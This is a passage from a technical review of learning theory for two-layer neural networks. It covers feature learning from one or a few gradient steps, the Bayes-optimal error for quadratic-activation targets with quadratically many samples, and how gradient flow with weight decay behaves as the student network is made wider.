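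Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, proved the formula for odd activations when the gradient step uses at least d^(1+ε) samples for some ε > 0. If it uses only a multiple of d, they found that the leftover gradient is larger in some directions than in others. The model of Cui, Pesce and colleagues does not account for this, so the formula is then an approximation, though a good one in the simulations. They also showed that a step of this size changes the shape and tails of the whole feature spectrum, whereas constant steps add at most an outlier to the weights.

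### Why samples of order d are enough here

The direction u has d unknown coordinates, so a sample of order d provides a constant number of labels per coordinate. Once the network has found u, it only has to learn a function of one variable. By contrast, the targets that give rise to the linear ceiling have on the order of d² unknown weights.

The gradient step still finds the direction of the linear part of those wide targets. However, each of a target's N* neurons has an overlap of only about 1/√N* with that direction, so the target is almost exactly linear along it. Being able to fit nonlinear functions of κ therefore does not help.

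Finding u from order-d samples also requires μ₁* ≠ 0. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) proved in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* that if the target's lowest nonconstant Hermite component has degree ℓ, a single step needs about d^ℓ samples to align with the target. For x₁³ − 3x₁, that is about d³ samples, no better than a kernel method. SGD on one example at a time needs about d², because later steps can build on a weak alignment from earlier ones.

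### Several steps

One step with n of order d aligns the weights with only one direction, however many the target depends on. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues showed that this can still be enough to learn a target of several variables when N is proportional to d. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂, the step finds x₁, and the target is linear in x₂ for any given x₁, so the refit can capture the product. For x₁ + x₂x₃, knowing x₁ doesn't help with the product. A linear predictor has a normalised error of 0.5 on both targets. In simulations with d = 256, one step cut the error drastically on the first target and gave no improvement over random features on the second.

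Further steps, each on a fresh batch of order d samples, can add directions. A step adds a direction if the target has a linear part along it when the directions already learned are held fixed. For example, the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂² equals √2·s + 2st, where s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and t = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The network learns s in the first step and t in the second, because 2st is linear in t for fixed s. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁² + x₂² instead equals √2·s + s² + t², which has no linear part in t for any s, so the network does not learn t in any fixed number of such steps. The multi-step theorem assumes polynomial activations and targets and, unlike the one-step results, a fixed number of neurons.

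*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) analyses a second gradient step when the width N is proportional to the input dimension d. If the step sizes are η₁ = N^α₁ and η₂ = N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the second step adds at most ⌊α₂/(1/2 − α₁)⌋ new directions to the weights. If α₁ + α₂ < 1/2, it adds none, and two steps on the same batch amount to one step of size η₁ + η₂.

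Whether the new directions have anything to do with the target depends on the data. With a fresh batch, they never align with a target direction whose linear coefficient is zero. With the same batch they can, because the first step has partly memorised the labels. The estimate β̂ contains the term yₖxₖ/n, and |xₖ|² is about d, so the prediction β̂·xₖ on a training example contains (d/n)yₖ. The second gradient therefore involves powers of y, and these can correlate with u·x even if y does not. If y = He₃(u·x), the second power of the prediction contributes an overlap of

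(d/n)² E[z He₃(z)³] = 324(d/n)².

Moniri and Hassani checked this with n = 40,000, d = 14,000, N = 20,000 and a tanh network, using exponents 0.3 and 0.4. The updated weights had two outliers, and the second aligned with u when the batch was reused but not with a fresh batch.

### One step compared with full training

With a sample size of order d, the first gradient step can only push every neuron along one line. For a target with two ReLU neurons, that line runs along the sum of the two neurons' directions. When Ba and colleagues trained a ReLU network with d = 512 and n = N = 5,120 on such a target beyond the first step, until the training loss was below 0.001, its neurons moved towards the two individual directions.

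Quadratic targets allow a comparison in numbers. A target xᵀBx has no linear part, so a step with n of order d finds nothing. If n is much larger than d², the gradient for neuron i is proportional to Bwᵢ, and the step turns wᵢ into (I + sB)wᵢ, where s grows with the step size. (This takes σ(z) = z² − 1 and equal starting values for the second layer.) The weights are still Gaussian, now with covariance proportional to (I + sB)², so the random features formula of Ghorbani and colleagues for non-isotropic weights gives the error after the refit. For exponentially distributed eigenvalues, unlimited data and the best positive s, it gives approximately:

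| ρ | No step | One step | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0 |

One gradient step gives roughly half the improvement of full training. It stretches the random weight vectors along the eigenvectors of B with large eigenvalues, but each weight vector remains a random mixture of all the eigenvectors.

All the results above assume isotropic Gaussian inputs, and the comparison could change again for structured inputs. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) drops that assumption for linear networks. It stretches the inputs along one direction and studies how the strength of the stretch and its alignment with the target affect whether one step lowers the test error.

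## The lowest possible error with quadratically many samples

When the number of samples n is of order d, the input dimension, no method learns more than the linear part of a wide random target. *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* called extending the analysis of the lowest possible error to n of order d² a crucial challenge, partly because Gaussian equivalence theorems did not extend to that many samples. In 2024, Maillard and colleagues solved the problem for targets with quadratic activation. They derived a formula for the Bayes-optimal error with n = αd² samples, which serves as a benchmark for gradient descent.

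The target has N* = ρ*d neurons, whose weight vectors wᵢ have independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d. The labels are

y = (1/N*) Σᵢ (wᵢ·x + √Δ zᵢ)²,

where the zᵢ are fresh standard Gaussians and Δ sets the strength of the noise inside each neuron. The Bayes-optimal predictor uses full knowledge of this recipe, including the width and the noise level, but not the weights. It averages the outputs of all possible networks, weighting each by its probability given the data.

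### From neurons to a matrix

Without noise, the label is y = xᵀSx/d, where

S = (d/N*) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ.

S is a d by d matrix whose eigenvalues average about 1. If N* < d, its rank is N*. The labels depend on the weights only through S, so learning the target means estimating S.

The mean of y carries almost no information, so subtract it and rescale, writing ỹ = √d(y − 1 − Δ). Up to terms that vanish as d grows,

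ỹ = Tr(ZS) + √δ·ξ, with Z = (xxᵀ − I)/√d and δ = 2Δ(2 + Δ)/ρ*.

Here ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The noise variance δ is the sum of 2Δ²/ρ* from the squares of the zᵢ and 4Δ/ρ* from the products of zᵢ with wᵢ·x.

Tr(ZS) is the sum of ZᵢⱼSᵢⱼ over all entries, so each label is a linear combination of the unknown entries of S, with coefficients known from the input. Although the network is quadratic in its weights, the problem is therefore linear regression with d(d+1)/2 unknowns. It differs from ordinary regression because S is structured and, most importantly, has low rank when ρ* < 1.

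The test error becomes a matrix error too. If Ŝ is an estimate of S, write

e = ‖S − Ŝ‖²/d.

The expected squared error on a fresh rescaled label, excluding its noise, is then 2e. Without data, the best estimate is the identity matrix, which gives e = 1/ρ*. Maillard and colleagues therefore report E = ρ*e, which is 1 without data and 0 for perfect prediction. The identity already captures the part of the target proportional to ‖x‖², which accounts for a share T = ρ*/(1 + ρ*) of the target's variance. The error as a share of that variance is E/(1 + ρ*).

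### Replacing the measurements with Gaussian matrices

The measurement matrix Z is hard to analyse because the d coordinates of x determine all of its roughly d²/2 different entries. Maillard and colleagues replace it with a symmetric Gaussian matrix G that has independent entries, with variance 1/d off the diagonal and 2/d on it.

The replacement works because S affects a label only through the single number Tr(ZS). In the eigenvector axes of S, with eigenvalues λⱼ, this number is

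Tr(ZS) = Σⱼ λⱼ(xⱼ² − 1)/√d,

a sum of d independent terms. If no eigenvalue dominates, the central limit theorem makes it nearly Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 2Tr(S²)/d. Tr(GS) is exactly Gaussian with the same mean and variance. A dominant eigenvalue would skew Tr(ZS), but a random target with N* proportional to d has none.

This argument covers one label and one matrix S, but the optimal predictor compares all possible matrices on about d² labels at once. The idea that the replacement still works came from research on ellipsoid fitting, the question of whether some ellipsoid centred at the origin passes through n random points. In that problem, xᵀSx must equal a constant at every point, so the same matrices xxᵀ appear, and Maillard and Bandeira proved in 2023 that a similar replacement works there.

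### Removing noise from a matrix

With Gaussian measurements, the problem reduces to recovering a matrix from a noisy copy of itself. To see why, take any estimate Ŝ with error e and compute the residual of each label,

rₖ = ỹₖ − Tr(GₖŜ).

It equals Tr(Gₖ(S − Ŝ)) plus the label noise, so its variance is 2e + δ. Now multiply each residual by its own measurement matrix, and add the rescaled average to the estimate:

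R = Ŝ + (d/2n) Σₖ rₖGₖ.

The mean of rₖGₖ is (2/d)(S − Ŝ), so R equals S on average. Each off-diagonal entry also has a random error of variance t/d, where

t = (2e + δ)/(4α).

R is therefore S plus a symmetric Gaussian noise matrix of strength t. (This calculation treats Ŝ as independent of the data. An algorithm that reuses the data needs a correction.)

Bun, Allez, Bouchaud and Potters worked out the best way to remove such noise in 2016. The target's weights have no preferred direction, so nothing is known in advance about the eigenvectors of S, and the best estimator keeps those of R. It changes only the eigenvalues. Noise makes eigenvalues repel each other, which pushes the largest ones up and the smallest ones down. The estimator undoes the push by replacing each eigenvalue λ with λ − 2t·h(λ), where h(λ) is the average of 1/(λ − λ′) over the other eigenvalues λ′. The error that remains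 is

F(t) = t·[1 − (4π²/3)·t·∫ μₜ(λ)³ dλ],

where μₜ is the density of the eigenvalues of R, that is, the Marchenko–Pastur density of S smeared out by noise of strength t. The square bracket is the share of the noise that the estimator leaves in place.

The optimal error is the value that reproduces itself when e = F(t) and t = (2e + δ)/(4α). Eliminating e gives the formula of Maillard and colleagues:

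1 − 2α + δ/(2t) = (4π²/3)·t·∫ μₜ(λ)³ dλ,

E = 2αρ*t − ρ*δ/2.

The right-hand side of the first equation is the share of the noise that the estimator removes, and it depends on the target's width through μₜ. On the left, 2α is the number of labels divided by the number of unknown entries, and δ/(2t) accounts for the label noise. The second equation converts the solution t into the test error. Maillard and colleagues derived the same equations differently, by finding the free entropy of the problem and maximising it.

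### The error curve

Solving these equations numerically for ρ* = 0.5 without noise gives approximately the following errors. The sample sizes are for d = 200, where the target has 100 neurons.

| α | n at d = 200 | Linear method | Best possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6,000 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 8,000 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 12,000 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.375 | 15,000 | 0.25 | 0 |
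| 0.5 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

The linear method runs least squares on all products xᵢxⱼ and picks the solution closest to the identity matrix. It recovers the part of S − I that lies in the span of the n measurement matrices. This part is a share 2α of the total, so the error is 1 − 2α at any ρ*. The optimal predictor does better because it also uses the eigenvalue distribution of S.

This advantage disappears for very wide targets. As ρ* grows, S − I increasingly resembles a Gaussian matrix with no further structure, and Maillard and colleagues find that the best possible error tends to 1 − 2α.

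By contrast, when the target is narrow (ρ* → 0), the best possible error depends only on the number of samples per weight, α/ρ* = n/(N*d). Until this ratio reaches 1/2, the error stays at 1, which is no better than without data. It then follows 4(α/ρ*)(1 − α/ρ*) and reaches zero at a ratio of 1. The threshold is 1/2 because S has N* eigenvalues near 1/ρ*, which stand out from the noise in R only if they exceed √t. Without data e = 1/ρ*, so t = 1/(2αρ*), and the condition becomes α/ρ* > 1/2.

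Maillard and colleagues found the same curve by holding N* fixed while d grows and then letting N* grow. This agreement links the proportional limit to the older theory of networks with a few neurons.

With label noise, the error falls smoothly as α grows and reaches zero only in the limit of infinite α.

### How many samples determine the target

Without noise, the best possible error reaches zero at a finite α, the perfect recovery threshold. A count of degrees of freedom gives its value. The target has N*d weights, but rotating the N* neurons into one another leaves S unchanged, and such a rotation has N*(N* − 1)/2 free parameters. The number of quantities to determine is therefore

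N*d − N*(N* − 1)/2 ≈ (ρ* − ρ*²/2)d².

For d = 200 and N* = 100, this is 20,000 weights minus 4,950 degrees of freedom for rotations, or about 15,000 samples. If N* ≥ d, S can be any symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, which has d(d+1)/2 free entries, so the threshold is α = 1/2.

Counting parameters doesn't prove that the labels determine S, but the error equation gives the same threshold. Near perfect recovery, t is small. If ρ* < 1, S is zero on the d − N* directions perpendicular to all the neurons, and with so little noise the estimator can identify these directions. It can then remove the noise from every entry of R whose row and column both correspond to these directions, a share (1 − ρ*)² of all entries. It can remove almost none of the noise from the other entries. Setting this share equal to 1 − 2α gives α = ρ* − ρ*²/2.

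Gamarnik and colleagues had proved in 2019 that d(d+1)/2 samples are enough when N* ≥ d, but the threshold for narrower targets was new. The threshold applies to the best possible method, and common training methods can need more samples, as Erba, Troiani and colleagues found in *The Nuclear Route* (2025) for students at least as wide as d.

### An algorithm that reaches the optimum

Averaging over all possible networks is not a practical way to compute a prediction. Maillard and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm called GAMP-RIE. The name combines generalised approximate message passing, an iterative method for regression with random inputs, with the rotationally invariant estimator that removes the matrix noise. Each round has four steps:

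1. Predict every training label from the current estimate Ŝ, which starts as a random matrix drawn like S.
2. Compute the residuals, and add to each a share of its value from the previous round.
3. Multiply each residual by its own measurement matrix, average, and add the rescaled result to Ŝ. This gives the noisy matrix R.
4. Replace each eigenvalue λ of R with λ − 2t·h(λ). The result is the new Ŝ.

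Step 2 needs the correction because Ŝ depends on the labels. Its predictions on the training examples are too close to those labels, so the plain residuals are too small. With the correction, the noise in R behaves as if Ŝ were independent of the data, and the errors of successive rounds follow e = F(t) and t = (2e + δ)/(4α).

These equations also give the algorithm's convergence rate without label noise. Close to perfect recovery, each round multiplies the error by (ρ* − ρ*²/2)/α, the threshold divided by the actual sample ratio. With 20% more samples than the threshold, the error is divided by 1.2 each round. Below the threshold, the multiplier in this formula is greater than 1 and the error cannot reach zero.

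If the equations have several solutions, the algorithm can get stuck at one with a high error. This happens for a target with a single quadratic neuron, where about d samples are enough for perfect recovery but message passing needs about 1.13d. Maillard and colleagues found only one solution in every case they checked at N* = ρ*d, so the algorithm should reach the best possible error in polynomial time.

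They tested this at ρ* = 0.5 with d = 100 and d = 200, once without noise and once with √Δ = 0.25. The noise variance is then about 13% of the variance of the part of the label that must be learned. At both sizes, the average error over eight runs was close to the theoretical curve. The algorithm needs to know the target's width and noise level, which a practitioner would have to estimate. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* and *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) extend it to other activations.

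### Theorems and conjectures

In 2024 much of this argument was still unproven. Maillard and colleagues derived the formula with the replica method and sketched a proof in three steps. They conjectured that Gaussian measurement matrices give the same free entropy as the real ones, and that a particular formula gives the free entropy of the Gaussian problem. They proved the third step, a formula for the free entropy of the matrix denoising problem. The reduction from the network to the matrix was also incomplete, because it treated the noise in each label separately instead of in all n labels together.

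Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025) proved the missing steps in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*. For the Gaussian replacement, they gradually turn each Z into a G and show that the free entropy hardly changes. For the Gaussian problem, they extend a method that had worked for unknown vectors with independent entries. The entries of S depend on each other, so the proof needs a separate bound on how much functions of S's eigenvalues fluctuate. They also show that the network and the matrix problem have the same optimal error.

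The theorem excludes ρ* = 1, where the bound on fluctuations fails, and requires some Gaussian noise added to the target's output. Xu and colleagues expect both restrictions to be artefacts of the proof. This is plausible, since the formula changes continuously across ρ* = 1 and the added noise can be arbitrarily weak. But the perfect recovery threshold concerns noiseless labels, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

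Xu and colleagues also extend the result to targets with a constant and a linear term. These two terms have only d + 1 coefficients, which a simple estimator recovers once n is much larger than d, so only the quadratic part is difficult to learn.

Maillard and colleagues' theorem gives the lowest possible error but doesn't cover GAMP-RIE. An earlier theorem tracks the algorithm's error from one iteration to the next if the measurement matrices are Gaussian. For the matrices that arise in this problem, Maillard and colleagues conjecture the same behaviour and support it with simulations.

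Maillard and colleagues extend the formula to random second-layer weights, which change only the eigenvalue distribution of S. Whether it also holds for non-Gaussian first-layer weights depends on a conjecture about matrix denoising that specialists dispute.

### Gradient descent without noise

Most practitioners would train a network by gradient descent. Maillard and colleagues compared this with the optimum at ρ* = 0.5 and d up to 200. The student had the same width as the target, and its starting weights came from the same distribution as the target's. Training minimised the squared error on the n examples without regularisation.

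Without label noise, a single run ended with almost exactly twice the lowest possible error. The researchers then trained 64 students from different starting points on the same data and averaged their matrices Ŝ, which brought the error close to the lowest possible.

We would expect a factor of two if gradient descent picked a random network from the Bayesian posterior. Given the data, the target's matrix S and a random draw S′ are independent and have the same distribution. The expected squared distance between them is therefore twice the variance of that distribution, while the expected squared distance from S to the posterior average equals the variance. Averaging 64 draws would bring the error to within about 2% of the optimum.

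Maillard and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent samples the posterior in this setting. The conjecture is surprising because gradient descent is designed to find one set of weights that fits the data, and its update rule does not make it choose among all such sets with their posterior probabilities. The evidence is limited to two error curves at one width ratio, and other distributions over networks that fit the data could produce similar errors.

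They also offer a heuristic explanation. Any Ŝ is a combination of the training matrices xxᵀ plus a remainder perpendicular to all of them, which has no effect on the fit to the training labels. Each run keeps a remainder from its random start, and averaging over starts cancels it. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the remainders cancelled completely, the average would be the solution of the linear method, whose error at α = 0.25 is 0.50, not 0.25. The averaged remainder must therefore contain information about S, presumably because every run is restricted to matrices of rank N* without negative eigenvalues.

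A single run also predicts poorly when data are scarce. Its error is twice the optimal error, which exceeds the linear method's error for α below about 0.25 at this width.

### Gradient descent with noise

With √Δ = 0.25, the averaged students came close to the lowest possible error only at small α, and a gap opened as the sample grew. Above α ≈ 0.3, averaging stopped helping because every run ended at the same function, whatever its starting point. The gap probably arises because gradient descent fits the noisy labels as closely as it can, whereas the optimal predictor also gives weight to networks that miss each label by roughly the size of the noise.

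Maillard and colleagues measured the sample size above which all runs agree. Without noise, it equals the perfect recovery threshold, α = 0.375 for this target. The sample size needed for agreement falls as the noise increases and levels off at about 0.2, so agreement between runs doesn't show that a network has learned the target.

A penalty on the size of the weights did not close the gap, and in these experiments it made the error worse. Even a small penalty made runs from different starting points agree, so averaging them did not help. In 2026, Martin and colleagues still described it as an open question whether gradient-based training can match the optimal predictions.

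## Gradient flow on limited data: what extra width does

In the experiments of Maillard and colleagues, the student had as many neurons as the target. In practice, nobody knows the right width in advance, and most networks have more neurons than their task requires. Two analyses of quadratic networks determine how the extra neurons affect the result of gradient descent on a fixed set of n = αd² examples. Both add weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, so that the end point of training doesn't depend on the random start.

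### Weight decay on a wide network

The notation is that of the previous section. The target is a matrix S, the label of example k is Tr(ZₖS) plus noise of variance δ, and e = ‖S − Ŝ‖²/d measures the error of an estimate Ŝ. The student's estimate is Ŝ = WWᵀ, where the N columns of W are the neurons' weight vectors. Training minimises

(1/4n) Σₖ (Tr(ZₖWWᵀ) − ỹₖ)² + (λ/d)‖W‖².

Erba and colleagues rewrite this as a problem about Ŝ alone. The penalty ‖W‖² equals Tr(WWᵀ), which is the sum of the eigenvalues of Ŝ. These are never negative, so the sum is also the nuclear norm of Ŝ, the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues. If N ≥ d, every symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues can be written as WWᵀ, and searching over W is the same as searching over all such matrices for the minimum of

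(1/4n) Σₖ (Tr(ZₖŜ) − ỹₖ)² + (λ/d)Tr(Ŝ).

This problem is convex because the residuals are linear in Ŝ and the average of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. The loss is not convex in W, but Erba and colleagues cite a theorem that every local minimum is global when N ≥ d, so any minimum that gradient descent converges to is global.

The nuclear norm penalty favours low-rank matrices. For example, a matrix whose only nonzero eigenvalue is 1 has nuclear norm 1, while a matrix with 100 eigenvalues of 0.1 has nuclear norm 10. Weight decay therefore steers a network with thousands of neurons towards functions that a few neurons could compute. Ridge regression on the products xᵢxⱼ, a kernel method with the same quadratic features, penalises the two matrices equally because their squared eigenvalues both add up to 1.

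For N ≥ d and λ > 0, Erba and colleagues derived exact formulas for the training error, the test error and the singular values of the trained weights. The formulas do not depend on the width N, provided one rescales the penalty to match the network's output scaling. A student with N = 100d then has the same test error as one with N = d. Their simulations with ρ* = 0.2 agree closely with the formulas, both for gradient descent at d = 300 and for a convex solver at d = 50 and d = 100.

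### Where gradient flow ends at any width

The convexity argument fails when N < d, because the average of two matrices of rank N can have rank 2N. Martin and colleagues handled this case in 2026 by analyzing the training dynamics directly.

Reusing the same examples makes the run hard to describe. The weights at any moment depend on the labels through everything that happened before, so the equations for large d contain a memory of the whole run. Martin and colleagues assume that late in training only the recent past matters. With s for training time, the equations then reduce to

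dW/ds = 2r(S + √t·G − WWᵀ)W − 2λW,

where G is a symmetric Gaussian matrix and t and r are constants. With unlimited data, gradient flow obeys the same equation with t = 0 and r = 1. Limited data therefore act like noise added to the target, and the flow ends where it would end if S + √t·G were the true target and data were plentiful.

Gradient flow ends at the matrix obtained from S + √t·G by keeping the N largest eigenvalues, subtracting q = λ/r from each, and replacing negative results with zero. The eigenvectors do not change. The subtraction comes from the penalty, since z = a − λ/r minimises (r/2)(z − a)² + λz.

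The strength of the noise is

t = (2e + δ)/(4α),

the same expression as for the optimal algorithm of Maillard and colleagues. Part of it comes from the noise in the labels and part from the network's own error. The noise arises in the same way too, because the gradient contains the same average of residuals multiplied by their matrices Zₖ. Without label noise, the noise disappears once the network has found the target.

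Gradient flow and the optimal algorithm both clean a noisy copy of S. The optimal algorithm corrects each eigenvalue by its own amount, which depends on the other eigenvalues, while gradient flow subtracts the same q from all of them and truncates.

The mean squared residual on the training set is r² times the mean squared residual on fresh noisy labels. If r = 0, the network fits its training labels exactly but still makes errors on new ones.

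### The width above which more neurons change nothing

When N ≥ d, the trained matrix has as many nonzero eigenvalues as S + √t·G has eigenvalues above q. Let ρ_min be this number divided by d. A student with N ≥ ρ_min·d has enough neurons to represent the same matrix and, according to the long-time equations, converges to it. It therefore computes the same function as a student with N ≥ d and has the same training and test errors.

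For targets with fewer than d neurons, ρ_min is below 1. In the d − N* directions that the target doesn't use, the eigenvalues of S + √t·G come only from noise, and about half of them are negative when the noise is weak. The network can't represent negative eigenvalues, so it needs no neurons for them, and subtracting q removes some of the positive ones too. Without the subtraction, the student uses ρ*d neurons for the target and half of the remaining (1 − ρ*)d for noise, which gives ρ_min = (1 + ρ*)/2, or 0.65 for ρ* = 0.3. A target with more than d neurons may leave no direction unused, and then ρ_min can reach 1.

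Martin and colleagues find that a stronger penalty lowers ρ_min, and that label noise tends to raise it, especially when α is large.

Erba and colleagues had already noted that their theorem extends to N < d whenever the best matrix has rank at most N. This identifies the matrix with the lowest loss but doesn't guarantee that gradient flow with so few neurons will find it. The equations of Martin and colleagues predict that it does. A student with fewer than ρ_min·d neurons uses all of them and ends at a higher training loss.

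### How many samples recover the target

The harm from extra width is clearest without label noise and in the limit of a small penalty, where one trains to convergence at a fixed positive λ and then lets λ go to zero.

Take a target with ρ* = 0.3. At matched width, ρ = 0.3, the student recovers it from n/d² = ρ* − ρ*²/2 = 0.255, the same number as for the best possible method. For a wide student, Martin and colleagues give the threshold

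ρ* − ρ*²/2 + ((1 − ρ*)²/2)·∫ x(x − h)σ(x)dx,

with the integral running from h to 2. Here σ(x) = √(4 − x²)/(2π) is the semicircle density, which describes the eigenvalues of G, and h solves

ρ*/(1 − ρ*) = (1/h)∫ (x − h)σ(x)dx,

with the same limits. For ρ* = 0.3 this gives h ≈ 0.50 and a first integral of about 0.295, so the threshold is 0.255 + 0.245 × 0.295 ≈ 0.327. At d = 100, a wide student needs about 3,270 examples instead of 2,550.

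Bookkeeping on the noise explains the number. The squared size of √t·G, divided by d, is t, and without label noise e = 2αt. The error can therefore shrink to zero only if the student's estimate retains at most a share 2α of the noise. Near recovery the noise is weak, and the shares follow from the same kind of count as for the optimal algorithm:

- A share 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 of the noise lies in rows or columns that belong to the target's own directions. No student can remove it.
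- The other 0.49 lies in the block of unused directions. A student of matched width has no neurons left for this block and drops all of it, so 2α = 0.51 and α = 0.255.
- A wide student that subtracts nothing keeps the positive eigenvalues of the block, which carry half of its squared size. It retains 0.51 + 0.245 = 0.755, which gives α = 0.3775.
- A wide student that subtracts q from every eigenvalue retains only about 0.092 of the block. The subtraction also lowers the target's own eigenvalues, which adds an error of about 0.052. The total is 0.654, which gives α = 0.327.

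The q in the last line minimizes the total, and training with vanishing weight decay produces this value. Below a certain sample size, the student fits its training labels exactly, so r goes to zero along with λ. Since q is λ/r, it can stay nonzero in this limit.

That sample size is the interpolation threshold. For a wide student and noiseless labels, Martin and colleagues, like Erba and colleagues before them, find

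½(½ + ρ* − ρ*²/2),

which is 0.3775 for ρ* = 0.3. Below it, many matrices without negative eigenvalues fit every label, and above it only the target does.

Recovering the target takes fewer examples than making the exact fit unique, because weight decay determines which exact fit training reaches. With d = 100 and 3,500 examples, a wide student could fit all the labels with many different matrices, most of which predict badly. The target has the smallest nuclear norm among them because 70 of its 100 eigenvalues are zero, so vanishing weight decay selects it. The number of examples needed for uniqueness is itself well below the 5,050 coefficients of a general quadratic function, because the student's matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, which excludes most of the matrices that would otherwise fit.

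At widths between ρ* and ρ_min, the student keeps only the largest noise eigenvalues, as many as it has spare neurons. For ρ* = 0.3 the formulas of Martin and colleagues give these values of n/d²:

| ρ | N at d = 100 | Recovery, vanishing penalty | Recovery, no penalty (conjectured) | Target is the only exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 0.35 | 35 | 0.299 | 0.289 | 0.306 |
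| 0.4 | 40 | 0.318 | 0.320 | 0.338 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.327 | 0.369 | 0.369 |
| 0.65 or more | 65 or more | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.378 |

The first few surplus neurons cause most of the increase in the amount of data needed, because the largest noise eigenvalues enter the learned solution first. With a vanishing penalty, the threshold stops rising at ρ ≈ 0.54, and neurons added beyond that point require no more data. These values do not depend on the strengths of the target's neurons or on the distribution of the student's initial weights.

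When the target is very narrow, the penalty increases the number of samples the student needs. Erba and colleagues solved the limit ρ* → 0 for a wide student with vanishing weight decay. The error stays at 1 until n = N*d/2, half the number of target weights, as it does for the best possible method. At n = N*d, where that method recovers the target, the wide student's error is still 0.89, and it reaches zero only at n = 3N*d. To suppress the largest noise eigenvalue, 2√t, the student must subtract the same amount from each target eigenvalue, and the resulting squared error of 4t per eigenvalue triples the recovery threshold. Even so, 3N*d is far below the number of samples at which the target becomes the only exact fit, which stays at about d²/4 however narrow the target is.

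### Training without a penalty

Without weight decay, the result of training depends on the initial weights when α is below the interpolation threshold. Martin and colleagues trained students with ρ = 0.7 on targets with ρ* = 0.5, starting from random weights of different sizes, and the curves of test error against α differed strongly below the threshold. The long-time equations don't apply there because they assume that early training has no lasting effect on the network. Above the threshold, the initial weights no longer affected the test error, and in a run with noisy labels the errors matched those predicted as the weight-decay penalty goes to zero.

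Based on many simulations, Martin and colleagues conjecture that an unpenalised student recovers a noiseless target when n/d² exceeds the smaller of ρ − ρ²/2 and the interpolation threshold. The expression ρ − ρ²/2 counts the free parameters of the student's matrix, just as ρ* − ρ*²/2 counts those of the target's. In the table, the student with 35 neurons needs less data without a penalty than with a vanishing one, while students with 40 or more neurons need more. Gradient flow without a penalty is thus also biased towards some exact fits, but not towards those with the smallest nuclear norm.

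### Noisy labels and double descent

With noisy labels, the student cannot recover the target perfectly, and the interpolation threshold becomes the largest sample size at which it can still fit every label. This threshold falls as the noise grows. For a wide student, it drops from 0.3775 at ρ* = 0.3 towards 0.25, which Erba and colleagues identify as the threshold for entirely random labels. The structure of a real target makes its labels easier to fit than random ones.

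The case of purely random labels can be solved almost by hand, by setting S = 0 in the long-time equations. The best prediction is then always zero, and every error comes from fitting noise. For a wide student and a vanishing penalty, the error above α = 1/4 is e = δ/(8α − 2). Below 1/4 the equations need a numerical solution. The results are:

| α | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
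| e/δ | 0.47 | 2.2 | infinite | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

With few labels, a matrix with small eigenvalues can fit them all, so fitting the noise adds limited test error. Near α = 1/4, only matrices with very large eigenvalues can fit every label. Above 1/4, the student can't fit every label, so it averages over the noise, and more data helps.

With a real target, the test error first falls as the student learns, and the later peak stays finite, which gives double descent in the number of samples. In the curves of Erba and colleagues for ρ* = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the test error develops a cusp at the interpolation threshold as λ decreases. Martin and colleagues find the peak in the same place for students narrower than d. Weight decay flattens the peak, as the ridge penalty does for random features. A positive λ keeps q above zero at the threshold, so the student still discards the weaker noise eigenvalues.

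Martin and colleagues didn't see the peak at low noise levels with the penalties they used, and they couldn't determine exactly where it sets in. They suspect that this depends on how λ compares with δ.

Noise also makes the length of training matter. In runs with ρ = 0.4, ρ* = 0.3 and λ = 0.01, the test error reached a minimum and then rose. The rise was mild for small α and grew with the number of samples over the plotted range. Stopping early would have given a lower test error, but the fall and the rise happened on the same timescale, with no long interval between them.

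### Which steps are proved

Erba and colleagues prove their result for N ≥ d. They replace the matrices Zₖ with Gaussian ones, using universality arguments similar to those of Maillard and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, and then track a message-passing algorithm whose fixed point is the minimiser. They derive their thresholds by informally expanding the theorem's equations.

The results for N < d rest on more assumptions. Martin and colleagues derive the equations with memory by a path-integral calculation from physics, which others have made rigorous only for networks of fixed width. They also replace the Zₖ by Gaussian matrices, which here must be valid throughout training, not just at the minimum. They support this replacement with an argument that isn't yet a proof and with a comparison at d = 150, where training with the Zₖ and training with Gaussian matrices gave very similar curves.

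The boldest assumption is that the memory fades. A stability calculation supports it for widths above ρ_min. Below ρ_min, the average response of the end point to a small disturbance grows like log d, so the assumption could fail in the limit even if it works at moderate d. Martin and colleagues ran gradient descent mostly at d = 100, averaging over 10 or more draws of the target, data and starting weights. The errors and full eigenvalue distributions agreed with the theory, including at ρ = 0.35 and ρ* = 0.3, where the student was below ρ_min at most of the tested sample sizes. For large α, the trained matrix in that experiment also had the predicted small cluster of eigenvalues from the 5 of the student's 35 neurons that aren't needed to match the target.

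Whether a student below ρ_min reaches the best matrix for its width is also unproved. The evidence that it does comes from Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with added random noise. After a long time, this process concentrates on the lowest values of the loss as the added noise goes to zero, and under similar assumptions its end point satisfies the same equations as gradient flow. At one noise level, the equations reproduce the Bayesian posterior that Maillard and colleagues derived. Noisy gradient descent could therefore reach the optimal error by averaging if it ran long enough, but this calculation doesn't give the time required.

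### Learning first and overfitting later

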